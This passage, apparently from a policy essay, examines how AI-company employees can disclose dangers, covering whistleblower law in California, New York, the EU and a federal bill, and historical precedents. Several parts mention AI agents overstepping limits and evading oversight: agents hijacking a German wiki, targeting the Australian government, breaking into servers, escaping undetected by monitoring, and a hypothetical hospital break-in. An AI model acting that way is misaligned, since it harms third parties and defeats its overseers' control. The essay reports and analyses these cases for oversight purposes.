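| "Right to Warn", 2024 | Nothing confidential | Public | Varied by signatory | Wider debate about protecting AI employees |
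| SEC complaint, 2024 | OpenAI's staff agreements | Regulator | Not publicly known | A senator's inquiry |
| Coxon, 2026 | His opinion | Public | Not publicly known | Over 100 million readers; interest in the Senate |
| Source for *The Information*, 2026 | Concerns about monitoring Astra | Press | Not publicly known | Source still unidentified |
| Korbak, Balesni and Wang, 2026 | Disputed | METR, by Korbak's account; other outsiders not fully known | Say they worked within their jobs | Dismissal; questions from Congress |

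None of these disclosures resembles a mass release of documents. Manning sent WikiLeaks hundreds of thousands of files, while Aschenbrenner admits to sharing only one edited document with outsiders. Nobody in the table is known to have published model weights, code or a full set of test results.

Larger disclosures also did not reliably bring harsher punishment. Kokotajlo told a newspaper about a specific safety failure and kept his shares, perhaps because he had already resigned and the company was under scrutiny. Aschenbrenner and the three researchers lost their jobs over contacts with a few specialists. But the company could not have dismissed Kokotajlo, and it may have had better grounds for dismissing the others than the public knows.

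### The German wiki

The public can also learn about an incident without help from employees. OpenAI's agents hijacked a German wiki. According to Nolan, OpenAI knew about this for months and disclosed it only after independent researchers had revealed it. The company has since conceded that it needs clearer standards for disclosing such incidents.

There were other incidents besides the wiki. In the week of the dismissals, OpenAI announced that it had alerted more than 100 outside organisations to "misaligned agent activity". In one case, OpenAI's agents had targeted the Australian government for the second time. No public information connects the three researchers to any of these incidents.

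If the reports about the wiki are right, some OpenAI employees must have known about it for months before the public did. Nobody is known to have leaked it, although the incident was embarrassing, easy to explain and probably safe to describe. Those who knew may have thought that the company would disclose it soon, that somebody else would speak up, or that it was too minor to risk a job over.

This weakens the argument that employees can stay silent because the company will tell outsiders what they need to know. It doesn't show that an employee should have gone to the press. The people who ran the wiki most needed to know, and OpenAI could have told them privately on the day it found out.

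The independent researchers also had evidence that outsiders often lack, because the agents had acted on somebody else's website. If a private test instead shows that a model can help someone make a biological weapon, the test leaves no trace on anyone else's computers. Outsiders then have almost no way to learn the result unless the company or one of its employees reports it.

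## Lawful ways for AI employees to report danger

An employee who wants to report a dangerous test result without leaking it needs someone she may lawfully tell and some assurance that she will keep her job. American intelligence staff have had an official way to report concerns to Congress since 1998 and some protection from reprisals since 2012. AI employees have newer, patchier rights that depend on where they work, what danger they report and whom they tell.

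### How intelligence staff report

The Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998 lets employees and contractors bring Congress an "urgent concern". This means a serious abuse, breach of law or deficiency in an intelligence activity, a false statement to Congress, or a reprisal for reporting. A complaint travels like this:

1. The employee takes it to an inspector general, an official who investigates an agency from the inside.
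2. The inspector general has 14 days to decide whether it seems credible.
3. If it does, the head of the agency has seven days to send it to the congressional intelligence committees.
4. If the inspector general rejects or misreports it, the employee may approach the committees directly, but must first tell the agency's head and follow instructions on protecting the secrets.

Presidential Policy Directive 19, which President Obama signed in October 2012, added the explicit ban on reprisals that the Act lacks. Under the directive, agencies may not punish employees, or take away their clearances, for reporting to a supervisor, the agency's head, an inspector general or the director of national intelligence. Employees may report illegality, gross waste, abuse of authority, or a "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety", even if nobody has broken a law. Congress put much of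 this into statute in 2014 and extended it to contractors such as Snowden in 2018, five years after his disclosures.

These channels have serious weaknesses. An employee who suffers a reprisal can appeal to a panel of inspectors general, but the panel can only recommend a remedy, and she generally can't sue. The definition of an urgent concern also excludes differences of opinion about public policy. An inspector general could easily have treated a complaint about the phone-records programme as a policy disagreement, since a secret court had approved the programme. Drake complained internally for years, but FBI agents still searched his house.

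The best-known test came in August 2019, when an intelligence officer complained that President Trump had pressed Ukraine's president to investigate a political rival. Michael Atkinson, the inspector general for the intelligence agencies, found the complaint urgent and credible. The acting director of national intelligence withheld it from Congress after Justice Department lawyers advised that the law did not cover it. Congress received it in late September, after a public dispute, and Trump dismissed Atkinson in April 2020. Congress has since given the inspector general sole authority to decide what counts as urgent, but that authority offers less protection if the president can dismiss the inspector general.

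### California

LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* calls section 1102.5 of the California Labor Code the most important existing protection for frontier AI employees. The section forbids retaliation against an employee who reports a suspected violation of any law or regulation to a government agency, a manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate. It protects her even if she is wrong, as long as she had reasonable cause for her suspicion.

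If an employee shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. Since 2024, courts have also presumed retaliation if the company punishes her within 90 days of the report, though the company can rebut that presumption.

Such rules matter because outsiders can rarely tell why a company dismissed someone. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns. OpenAI said she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies.

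The big gap in section 1102.5 is that it doesn't cover danger that breaks no law. LawAI imagines tests showing that a model, with a little trickery, gives excellent help to someone making a biological weapon. If the company releases the model anyway and no law forbids this, the section doesn't protect a tester who tells the government.

Trade-secret law has a similar gap. Section 1102.5 lets employers act against staff who breach the confidentiality of trade secrets. A 2016 federal law gives immunity to people who reveal a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer. LawAI notes that this immunity applies only if their sole purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of law.

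SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, took effect on 1 January 2026 and fills part of the gap. It protects reports to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or a manager or colleague who can deal with the problem. The employee must reasonably believe either that the company has violated SB 53, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a "catastrophic risk". That means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind:

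- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- a cyberattack, or conduct equivalent to a crime such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight
- a model evading the control of its developer or user

LawAI criticised an earlier draft whose threshold was more than 100 casualties. It pointed out that the draft would probably not protect an employee who found that a model gave terrorists excellent advice on conventional explosives. The final law lowered the number but probably still would not protect that employee. It also covers fewer people than the draft, which included contractors and unpaid advisers. The final law protects only employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents.

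Sayidali and colleagues describe SB 53 as protecting safety disclosures only above the catastrophic threshold. They overlook the protection for reporting violations of SB 53 itself, which could matter more in practice. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and then follow it. If a company promises to monitor its models during tests and doesn't, it may have broken state law, and employees who report it can rely on section 1102.5. Unfortunately, this means employees have more to report at a company with detailed safety promises than at one with vague promises.

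SB 53 also bars contracts that would prevent these reports. Large developers must run an internal channel for anonymous reports, send monthly updates to the person who reported, and brief their directors every quarter. From 2027, the attorney general must publish anonymised information about employees' reports each year.

### New York and Illinois

New York's Labor Law section 740, in its current form since January 2022, protects employees, former employees and individual contractors who report a suspected violation of law. It also protects those who report conduct by their employer that they reasonably believe poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. They may report to a supervisor or to a public body such as Congress, a regulator or the police.

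Before going to a public body, employees must make a good-faith effort to tell their employer. The law waives this requirement in several situations, such as when the danger is imminent and serious, when employees reasonably fear that a manager would destroy evidence, or when they reasonably believe that their supervisor already knows about the problem and won't fix it. New York's frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027 and will give employees more possible violations to report.

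Sayidali and colleagues name New York as the exception among states, which mostly protect only reports of illegality. But LawAI points out that Illinois also protects employees who believe in good faith that their employer's activity poses a substantial and specific danger. Few frontier AI employees work in Illinois, so the gap in California's law still matters for most frontier AI employees.

### Europe

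Article 87 of the EU AI Act applies the EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive to breaches of the Act. It took effect on 2 August 2026, although the European Commission's AI Office, which supervises the most capable models, had opened an anonymous reporting tool in November 2025. The directive covers employees, contractors, volunteers, shareholders and job applicants. They may report to the employer or directly to an authority, which normally has three months to respond, or six in justified cases.

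Unlike the American laws, the directive sometimes protects people who go public. They may do so in the following circumstances:

- they have reported to an authority, and nobody took appropriate action in time
- they reasonably believe the breach may pose an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, such as a risk of irreversible damage
- they reasonably believe that reporting to an authority would bring retaliation or had little prospect of success

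This is very close to Delmas's act condition, including her exception for useless channels.

The EU Whistleblower Directive protects people who report breaches of law, not danger as such. But the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so neglecting a danger will often be a breach. The directive takes effect through each member state's own laws, so it clearly helps an employee in Paris or Dublin but probably doesn't help one in San Francisco. It would have done little for someone like Edward Snowden in Europe, because it leaves the protection of classified information to other laws.

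### The federal bill

No general American statute protects private-sector whistleblowers, though specific laws protect those in the railway and food industries. According to Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows*, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act may protect staff of publicly traded AI companies who report securities or shareholder fraud.

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a bill before the U.S. Congress, would protect employees who report security lapses that could let someone steal AI technology, so it would probably have covered Aschenbrenner's 2023 memo. It would also protect reports of "AI violations", which include breaches of federal law and any failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security.

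American courts already apply this standard in cases about federal employees. In *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2008), a police chief had told the *Washington Post* that staff shortages were endangering people in Washington's parks. The appeals court said the test depends on how likely the harm is, how soon it might happen, and what kind of harm it is. In *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, Bullock and Arnold (2025) expect that the bill wouldn't protect reports of highly speculative future harms. An employee would probably fail the test by saying that superintelligence might kill everyone, but would have a much better chance if they named a model, a flaw and a release date.

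The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), which supports AI insiders, backs the bill but wants it strengthened. AIWI and the Center for AI Risk Management and Alignment (CARMA) want to remove the requirement of a "failure to appropriately respond", which they call undefined (CARMA and AIWI, 2026). They have a point, because an employee may know that a model is dangerous without knowing what executives have decided to do about it.

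The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect reports to recipients including regulators, Congress, and supervisors with authority to act, according to AIWI. Employees couldn't sign these rights away, and companies couldn't use a clause agreed in advance to force a dispute into private arbitration. An employee who suffered retaliation would complain to the Labor Department, and could sue in federal court if the department didn't act. Congress.wiki's unofficial summary of the act lists reinstatement and double back pay among the remedies.

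Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the bill in May 2025. The stand-alone version was still in committee in mid-2026, according to PolicySoup's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Sayidali and colleagues considered the amendment the proposal's best chance of a vote.

Opposition to the war in Iran then complicated the defence bill's passage. Senate Democrats blocked the Senate's version in July, and a week later the House passed its own by 216 votes to 212 (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*). In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) was still comparing the House's bill with the Senate committee's text. No federal AI whistleblower law is known to have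 passed by early December, though negotiators could still add the protections to the final defence bill. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a broader discussion draft from Rep. Obernolte's office, has its own section against retaliation.

### An employee who foresees an escape

Suppose a safety researcher at a large developer learns that next week's test will give a swarm of AI agents a way onto the internet, and that the company's monitoring won't detect it. She expects the agents to break into other companies' servers. Sayidali and colleagues raise a similar case, based on the Hugging Face intrusion, and say it is unclear whether current law would protect her.

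The table shows when each law would protect her, assuming that she works where it applies.

| Law | Manager | Government | Outside evaluator | Newspaper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California section 1102.5 | If she reasonably suspects a violation of law | Same | No | No |
| California SB 53 | If she reasonably suspects catastrophic danger or a violation of SB 53 | Same | No | No |
| New York section 740 | If she reasonably suspects a violation, or a danger to public health or safety | Same, usually after telling the employer | No | No |
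| EU AI Act and directive | If she reasonably suspects a breach of the AI Act | Same, with no need to tell the employer first | Not clearly | Only in the circumstances listed above |
| Federal bill (not law) | If she reasonably suspects a violation of federal law, or a danger the company is mishandling | Same | No | No |

In California, the employee would struggle to show that the harm is large enough. SB 53 lists a model evading control as an incident, but nobody has reported that the Hugging Face intrusion killed anyone or cost anything close to $1 billion, so even an exact prediction of it would have fallen short of the threshold. She could argue that the next escape might be much worse, or that the test would break a promise in the company's published framework. The second argument is safer, but she should probably see a lawyer before relying on either.

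In New York, she would have to persuade a court that break-ins at software companies endanger public health or safety, rather than property and privacy. That would be easier if the agents might reach a hospital. The federal bill would help her more because it covers national security.

The EU's whistleblower directive protects reports to authorities and, in some circumstances, disclosures to the public. Oddly, an AI employee's confidential conversation with a private outside evaluator is neither, even though it is usually less risky than a newspaper article.

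### Should the law protect disclosures to evaluators?

Charlie Bullock thinks the law doesn't and shouldn't protect disclosures to private safety organisations, largely for reasons he gave in a 2025 article with Mackenzie Arnold. Bullock and Arnold warn that an overly broad law would let disgruntled employees hand technical secrets to competitors with impunity. They therefore approve of the federal bill protecting danger reports only when they are made to officials or people inside the company. LawAI, where both work, adds that a company could obtain a rival's model weights by hiring someone with access to them, and that published details of a dangerous capability could help bad actors reproduce it.

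There are good reasons not to protect every disclosure to anyone who claims to work on safety. A private group may have poor security, and no voter or court chose it to guard the information.

Evaluators often understand the evidence better than officials do, but they depend on employees to tell them what the company has left out. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, recommend both whistleblower protections and legal safe harbours for outside evaluators, as ways to learn more than companies choose to publish. Even with a safe harbour, evaluators can't do much if employees are afraid to answer their questions.

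Federal employees already have broader rights. In 2003, soon after warnings of a hijacking plot, an air marshal named Robert MacLean learned that his agency planned to take marshals off certain overnight flights. He asked a supervisor, who said the agency wanted to save money on hotels. He then called an inspector general's office, where an agent told him nothing could be done. MacLean told a reporter, and the agency dropped the plan within a day. It later fired him, but in 2015 the Supreme Court ruled that the law protecting federal whistleblowers covered his disclosure, because no statute specifically prohibited it.

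Bullock could reply that the government can accept this rule because it classifies its most dangerous information, and the rule doesn't protect public disclosures of classified information. Companies have no comparable system that an outsider could trust to separate dangerous information from information that is only embarrassing.

A narrower protection would answer most of his objections. Legislators could protect confidential disclosures to an evaluator that the company has hired or the government has approved, on subjects within the evaluation's scope. Obernolte's draft already provides for independent verification organisations, and these could make up the approved list. Rivals wouldn't be on it, so they would gain nothing by poaching an employee. The researcher could tell the evaluator about next week's test, but could not send the details to a friend at a think tank.

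### A central office

LawAI wants any federal law to create a hotline or a government office for AI reports, partly because companies would worry less about their secrets if the reports went to one secure office. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) describes an office that would accept anonymous tips, investigate them, pay rewards, and advise employees who aren't sure whether they have reasonable grounds.

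Their model is the SEC's programme, which pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the sanctions that result from their tips. Beri and Baker credit it with more than $4 billion in penalties between 2010 and 2023. That may be an underestimate, because Bullock and Arnold put its awards at more than $2.2 billion, which would imply over $7 billion in sanctions even at the maximum rate of 30 per cent.

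The SEC also shows how such an office can disappoint people. In fiscal year 2024 it received about 24,980 tips and made awards to 47 whistleblowers. Critics say the office is badly understaffed, with 30 to 50 people each handling at least 500 tips a year.

Beri and Baker also studied 30 whistleblowers, drawn at random from public lists of notable cases between 1978 and 2020. Employers or others retaliated against 57 to 67 per cent of them. Half made their first report to someone outside the organisation, and at least 83 per cent made their last report to an outsider. At least 40 per cent had doubted that anyone would act on their reports. Beri and Baker acknowledge that their sample favours famous and successful cases, so the exact percentages don't mean much. But they cite other research that found the same shift towards reporting to outsiders.

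The SEC's rewards would be hard to copy because they come out of fines, and a danger that breaks no law produces no fine. Even a violation of SB 53 carries a maximum penalty of $1 million, so a 30 per cent reward would be at most $300,000, less than a fifth of what Kokotajlo's shares were worth. Beri and Baker suggest larger sanctions or a higher percentage for AI. Without either change, staff would probably value the office more for its legal advice and its ability to keep their names secret than for its rewards.

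### When an employee should use a channel first

Delmas's act condition, that a leaker try lawful channels first, is much more demanding when a channel works. If the attorney general's office has people who understand AI and can act before next week's test, the researcher can prevent the harm without breaking her promise or risking a dangerous publication. She also gets a second opinion from someone who doesn't own shares in the company, which reduces the risk that she is acting only because she is more alarmed than her colleagues.

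A channel may be useless because it doesn't cover the kind of danger being reported, because its staff can't or won't act, or because it is too slow. SB 53's monthly updates are adequate for a long-running problem but far too slow for a test that starts in a few days. An internal channel may also send the report to the executives who approved the test, although SB 53's quarterly briefings to directors should make it harder for those executives to suppress it.

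It is less clear whether employees are justified in going to the press when a reporting channel works but is dangerous to use, as Snowden said it was for him. Fear of dismissal is a good excuse for saying nothing, but a weaker one for going to the press, which is usually at least as dangerous. The excuse is strongest when employees can leak anonymously but can't report anonymously, and an office that accepts anonymous tips would remove it.

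When one channel fails, the others may still work. New York's exceptions let an employee skip her employer, but they don't protect her if she skips the public body too. If OpenAI's staff lost faith in its internal channels after the October dismissals, they would have reason to go to the attorney general before going to a newspaper. If the attorney general and Congress don't act on her report, an employee has a much stronger case for telling a reporter that the danger exists, but she would still have to leave out anything that could help someone cause it.

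## How far the state cases carry over to AI companies

Suppose an AI company employee has reported a danger to the state attorney general and to Congress, and neither has done anything. She is thinking of giving some of the company's documents to a reporter. A friend reminds her that Ellsberg turned to the newspapers after the senators let him down, and that most people now think he was right. The friend's argument goes like this:

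1. Ellsberg's leak was justified.
2. Certain features of the leak justified it.
3. Her leak would have the same features.
4. No difference between the two cases defeats the likeness.
5. Therefore her leak would be justified too.

Few people now dispute that Ellsberg's leak was justified, which makes it a stronger precedent for disclosures from AI labs than Snowden's. Many people who are glad Snowden exposed the phone-records programme don't approve of his copying files about military capabilities. Anyone who cites his case therefore needs to specify which of his actions they think were right.

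It is harder to say what justified Ellsberg's leak. It seems to have mattered that officials had misled the public about a war, that he had documents to prove it, that he tried members of Congress first, and that he held back the diplomatic volumes. His courage can't be what justified the leak, because spies risk prison too. Delmas's conditions on subject, lawful alternatives and harm cover the first four factors, but not two others that probably helped. The papers stopped in 1968, so they revealed few current plans, and they described what a government had done in its citizens' name. An AI company's secrets are usually current, and the company doesn't act in the public's name.

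Critics of leaking can cite precedents too. Manning sent WikiLeaks far more than she could have read, and an engineer who uploaded a company's entire shared drive would be wrong for the same reason. That is a good argument, but it applies only to leaks of more material than the leaker could have read.

### Secrecy that no voter authorised

Delmas thinks leaking state secrets is presumptively wrong because citizens of a democracy have decided together who controls those secrets. She thinks states can be more or less legitimate, so the presumption can be weak. After the 2008 Sichuan earthquake, the artist Ai Weiwei published a list of the children who had died, because the Chinese government hadn't recorded the casualties. Delmas counts this as interfering with the state's power, but doesn't think it was even presumptively wrong, because she assumes the state had little legitimacy.

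An employee who publishes an AI company's secrets doesn't overrule voters, because voters didn't choose the company's board. Most of Delmas's presumption against leaking government secrets therefore doesn't apply to these disclosures.

A defender of the company could argue, with some merit, that a leak still indirectly defies a democratic decision, because elected legislators wrote the laws that protect trade secrets and enforce contracts. But legislators passed trade-secret laws mainly to stop rivals from profiting from other people's work, not to let companies hide dangers from the people at risk. California and New York have also made exceptions for some reports of danger, but only those made to officials or inside the company.

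Outsiders also have fewer ways to find out what a company is doing than what a government is doing. Reuters had a legal right to request the Baghdad helicopter video, although it never got it from the military. It would have no such right to an AI company's test results. In *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Katyal criticizes courts for too often refusing to let defendants see the code of software that produced the evidence against them. She argues that whistleblowers can help correct this imbalance while legislators are reluctant to act. She writes about discrimination by algorithms rather than catastrophe, but outsiders have the same trouble seeing inside the company in both cases.

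Other reasons for keeping quiet don't depend on voters. The employee promised not to reveal how the company trains its models, and she probably accepted a generous salary and some shares in return. Making that promise wasn't wrong, as promising to conceal a murder would be. If the company uses the promise to hide a danger, she has much less reason to keep it, but only for information about the danger.

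Competitors can read what an AI company's employee leaks to the press, so an employee who leaks because she wants the industry to slow down may end up showing a competitor a shortcut. Foreign intelligence services also want the secrets of frontier models, whether a government or a company holds them.

An employee of an AI company needs less justification to reveal that a danger exists than Daniel Ellsberg needed to leak the Pentagon Papers, but she may need just as much to reveal anything a competitor or thief could use.

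### Warnings about harm that hasn't happened

Ellsberg, Manning and Snowden mostly exposed things that officials had already done or were still doing. This is typical of famous whistleblowers. The wrongdoing was ongoing in 80 per cent of the 30 cases that Beri and Baker studied, and at least 90 per cent of the whistleblowers knew its general nature and scope. When an AI employee fears what next year's model will do, neither she nor her chief executive can have that kind of knowledge.

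A warning about the future can count as whistleblowing under Kumar and Santoro's definition, which includes disclosures about "potential danger to the public interest" and covers private organisations as well as public ones. According to Aix-Marseille School of Economics' *Whistle-blowing is not just necessary, it’s also measurable*, they require a disclosure to inform its intended audience and to have adequate backing, and a statement such as "I've seen things that worry me" meets neither requirement.

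TU Delft's course materials include a list of conditions for corporate whistleblowing that sets a stricter standard. The whistleblower must have evidence that would convince "a reasonable, impartial observer" that she is right about the threat. The list goes back to the philosopher Richard De George, who thought employees needed such evidence before they had a duty to speak out, but not before they were allowed to. On his view, an employee with a plausible but disputed forecast may speak out but doesn't have to.

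Reasonable, impartial people disagree widely about the risks of AI, so few forecasts will convince them all. An employee can often avoid this problem by disclosing a fact about the present. For example, instead of warning that the company's next model might escape its control, the employee could report that the company skipped a test for this risk after telling the public it would run one. A reporter can check that claim, and it is much closer to what Ellsberg exposed, which was a gap between what officials knew and what they said. Readers can then judge the risk for themselves.

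Some public servants, including Gun and the air marshal Robert MacLean, have warned of future harm, and these two could each name a specific, imminent decision. MacLean's agency dropped its plan, so nobody can tell whether he prevented a hijacking. An AI employee whose warning works will also struggle to prove that it prevented harm, because sceptics can always say that nothing would have happened anyway. Walzer leaves the judgement of a whistleblower to the whistleblower's fellow citizens, but in a case like this they may never know enough to make it.

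A whistleblower at an AI company may not be able to wait for clearer evidence. Transformer points out that catastrophic risks could emerge long before a company releases a model. Outsiders would then see nothing until something went wrong.

### Theodore Hall

Theodore Hall is a better precedent than Manning for people who want AI employees to keep quiet. Hall joined the Manhattan Project at 18 and was its youngest scientist. Gusterson (2023) recounts that Hall was alarmed by reports that General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, had called the Soviet Union the bomb's "real" target. In 1944 Hall and a friend, Saville Sax, contacted the Soviet consulate in New York. They first passed on the names of physicists at Los Alamos, and then detailed information about the design of the plutonium bomb. Near the end of his life, Hall said he had wanted to break the American monopoly on the bomb.

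American codebreakers identified Hall from Soviet cables in 1949, according to The Nation. The FBI questioned him in 1951, and he admitted nothing. To convict him, prosecutors would have had to reveal in court that the government could read the cables, so they never charged him. Like Ellsberg, he escaped conviction for reasons unrelated to whether he had acted rightly.

Hall's case is relevant to AI companies even though he was a spy who gave what he knew to a foreign government rather than the public. He reasoned much as a frightened AI employee might. He thought that his employer was building something that could kill millions of people, that its leaders might misuse it, and that he could do something about it. Readers can accept that he was sincere and still think he was wrong.

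Hall might have had an excuse for ignoring lawful channels. Senior physicists such as Niels Bohr and Leo Szilard took their worries about the bomb to the government without success, so a teenager had little chance of doing better. He still fails Delmas's conditions because he informed no citizens and gave a working design to Stalin.

Hall didn't know that another Los Alamos physicist, Klaus Fuchs, was passing similar information to the Soviets. Thousands of people worked on the project, and a couple of them were enough to give the design away, as the unilateralist's curse would predict. Gusterson reports that the information is thought to have brought the first Soviet test forward by about two years.

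Hall's disclosure may have prevented an American attack, or it may only have helped to start an arms race sooner. In the 1990s Gusterson interviewed a Soviet weapons designer who said that after the 1949 test he could sleep again, because his country was finally safe from the Americans. But Gusterson thinks living in Hall's world is "nothing to celebrate". Even if things turned out better than they would have otherwise, Hall was about 19 and was guessing how two superpowers would behave for decades.

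An AI engineer would be following Hall's example if she feared that one company or country was about to monopolise powerful AI and gave its best model to a rival to prevent this.

### The hydrogen bomb article

Hall both betrayed a trust and spread a dangerous design, so someone could condemn him for the betrayal alone. The case of the magazine *The Progressive* involved no such betrayal. Howard Morland, the freelance writer who worked out how a hydrogen bomb operates, had no security clearance and had promised nobody anything. He visited weapons plants, interviewed staff with the Department of Energy's permission, and read what was publicly available. In February 1979 the magazine sent the department his article and asked it to check the technical details. The government sued to stop publication.

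In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), Judge Robert Warren ordered the magazine not to publish the technical parts of its article on nuclear weapons while the case continued. He could find "no plausible reason why the public needs to know the technical details" to debate the issue. He said the Pentagon Papers were different because they described events three to twenty years old, the government had shown little danger beyond embarrassment, and no statute like the Atomic Energy Act specifically prohibited revealing them.

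Warren relied most on what he called the "disparity of risk". Wrongly stopping the article would seriously damage press freedom, but somebody could correct that error later, whereas wrongly allowing it might help cause a nuclear war. He accepted that nobody could build a hydrogen bomb in a basement, but thought the article could help a medium-sized country build one faster.

Two people closely associated with the Pentagon Papers also thought that bomb designs were different. Bickel, who represented the *Times* in 1971, told the Supreme Court that he would draw the line at the hydrogen bomb. Ellsberg told Morland that nuclear weapon designs should stay secret. Ellsberg's example therefore offers little support to an AI employee who wants to publish a dangerous design.

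The *Progressive* case is a shaky precedent in other ways. One trial judge made a preliminary ruling, and no appeals court decided whether he was right. In September 1979 a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, printed a letter containing similar information. The government then dropped its case, and *The Progressive* published the article that November, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.)*. Nobody has publicly traced any country's hydrogen bomb to the article.

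Warren's reasoning also has a weakness that AI companies could exploit. If the worst outcome is bad enough, the disparity of risk seems to justify suppressing almost anything, however unlikely that outcome is. A company could say that any fact about its models might contribute to a catastrophe. Anyone who hears this claim should ask who would use the fact, what they would do with it, and how much time it would save them.

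### Separating the warning from the recipe

In most AI cases, as in Morland's, the public can follow the debate without the dangerous details. Companies evidently agree. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes Microsoft's commitment to publish information about a model's capabilities, test results and risk classification, while taking care "to minimize information hazards". A careful employee could try to do the same, though she would have to decide alone what was hazardous. Microsoft also reserves the right to protect commercially sensitive information, and a company could easily label embarrassing information that way.

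An employee may need the dangerous details to prove that she is right. Suppose she tells a reporter that a model helps people make a virus, and the company denies it. The best proof is the transcript containing the model's instructions for making the virus. She will want to show more of it if the company's denials get stronger.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) points out that auditors can verify information that is too sensitive to publish, and can check that a company has removed details from its public statements only where appropriate. The public then has to trust the auditor, but it doesn't have to rely on the company's word, and the sensitive details can stay unpublished.

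Revealing only that a method works can sometimes help a rival develop the same capability, because the rival will stop wasting time on other methods. During the *Progressive* case, scientists at Argonne National Laboratory complained that the government's sworn statements had confirmed that Morland's design was basically correct. Nobody could have learned that from public sources. An AI company that sues a leaker may likewise confirm to its competitors that the documents are real.

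Warren also offered, as a compromise, to appoint five mediators with security clearances: two senior weapons scientists, two people from the media, and a lawyer or retired judge as chair. They would have discussed with both sides which details to cut. The two sides didn't agree to this, but a similar panel could be useful when an AI company and a newspaper disagree about what is safe to print.

### Five invented disclosures

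An employee also has to choose whom to tell. A regulator can order the company to act and can usually keep a secret. An evaluator may understand the evidence better but usually can't force the company to act. A journalist can reach the public and will probably check the story first. A post online is immediately available to everyone, including people who want to misuse the information, and nobody checks it first.

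British law sets different tests for different recipients. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) explains that workers who go to a regulator must reasonably believe that the matter falls within its remit and that their allegations are substantially true. If they go to the media, the disclosure must also be reasonable in all the circumstances and not made for personal gain. The test gets harder as the recipient gets further from the employer, according to Linklaters' *Blowing the whistle to the media*, although the law makes separate provision for an "exceptionally serious failure". Distance from the employer is a decent rule of thumb, but the recipient's ability to keep dangerous details secret matters more. An evaluator may be as much of an outsider as a newspaper and much better at keeping those details secret.

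The table applies Delmas's conditions to five imaginary disclosures from a private company. It shows what an employee could justify morally, which may differ from what the law protects.

| Disclosure | Regulator | Evaluator | Journalist | Open internet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concealed incident | Yes | Yes, if it is investigating the company | Yes, if officials don't act | At most an edited summary |
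| Suppressed test result | Yes | Yes, and it can repeat the test | The finding, not the transcripts, if officials don't act | No transcripts |
| Security weakness | Yes, through a secure channel | Only if it can help to fix the flaw | Perhaps the neglect, but not the flaw | No |
| Infrastructure design | Only what bears on a danger | Only what bears on a danger | No | No |
| Model weights | Supervised access, not a copy | Supervised access, not a copy | No | No |

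**The concealed incident.** During a test, a company's AI agents break into a hospital's booking system and stay there for two days. No patient is harmed, and executives decide not to tell the hospital. This is serious wrongdoing that has already happened, so it satisfies the subject condition as clearly as the Pentagon Papers did. The employee should try a regulator first. If that fails, she can tell a reporter, leaving out patients' names and the agents' method. Posting the raw logs online would gain her little and might expose the patients. The hospital needs to know more urgently than any of the recipients in the table, and telling it privately would probably do the least harm.

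Suppose a company's tests show that a model gives beginners substantial help with making a biological weapon, but the company releases it anyway and announces that the tests found nothing alarming. The false announcement is wrongdoing, but an employee would have grounds for disclosure even if the company had said nothing, because Delmas's condition also covers policies that the public ought to debate. An evaluator is especially useful here because it can repeat the test and may discover that the employee has misunderstood the result. If officials won't act, she can give a reporter the finding, its date and the company's contradictory statement. She should refer anyone who wants more proof to the evaluator rather than hand over the test transcripts.

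Suppose an employee knows of a security flaw that would let a skilled intruder copy the company's models, and managers have put off fixing it for six months. Security researchers who find flaws in ordinary software often give the company a deadline, commonly 90 days, and then publish. That makes sense when customers can protect themselves by installing an update or switching the product off. But the public can't protect a company's model weights, so publishing this flaw would mainly help thieves. The employee should go to a regulator or a government security agency. Thieves can learn where to look from even a vague newspaper story about poor security, so she should go to the press only if she thinks public pressure is the only way to get the flaw fixed.

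Suppose an engineer has infrastructure diagrams that show how her company connects its chips to train models cheaply. The diagrams reveal no wrongdoing and give the public little to debate, so leaking them would fail the subject condition. If they also show that the company can't shut its agents down quickly, she could report that fact and show the relevant diagram to a regulator or evaluator who needs it. If OpenAI's October dismissals did partly concern information about its infrastructure, it matters a great deal whether METR needed that information for its investigation.

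Regulators and evaluators don't need a copy of a model's weights to learn that it is dangerous, because they can test it on the company's own computers. The best argument for publishing the weights is Hall's, that no one should have a monopoly on something so powerful. Some companies publish the weights of their own models, and leaking an obsolete model might do little damage. But an employee who leaked a frontier model's weights would be taking a bigger gamble than Hall did. The Soviet Union needed factories and about four years to turn his information into a bomb, whereas anyone with enough computing power could use the weights immediately.

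### If the government takes over

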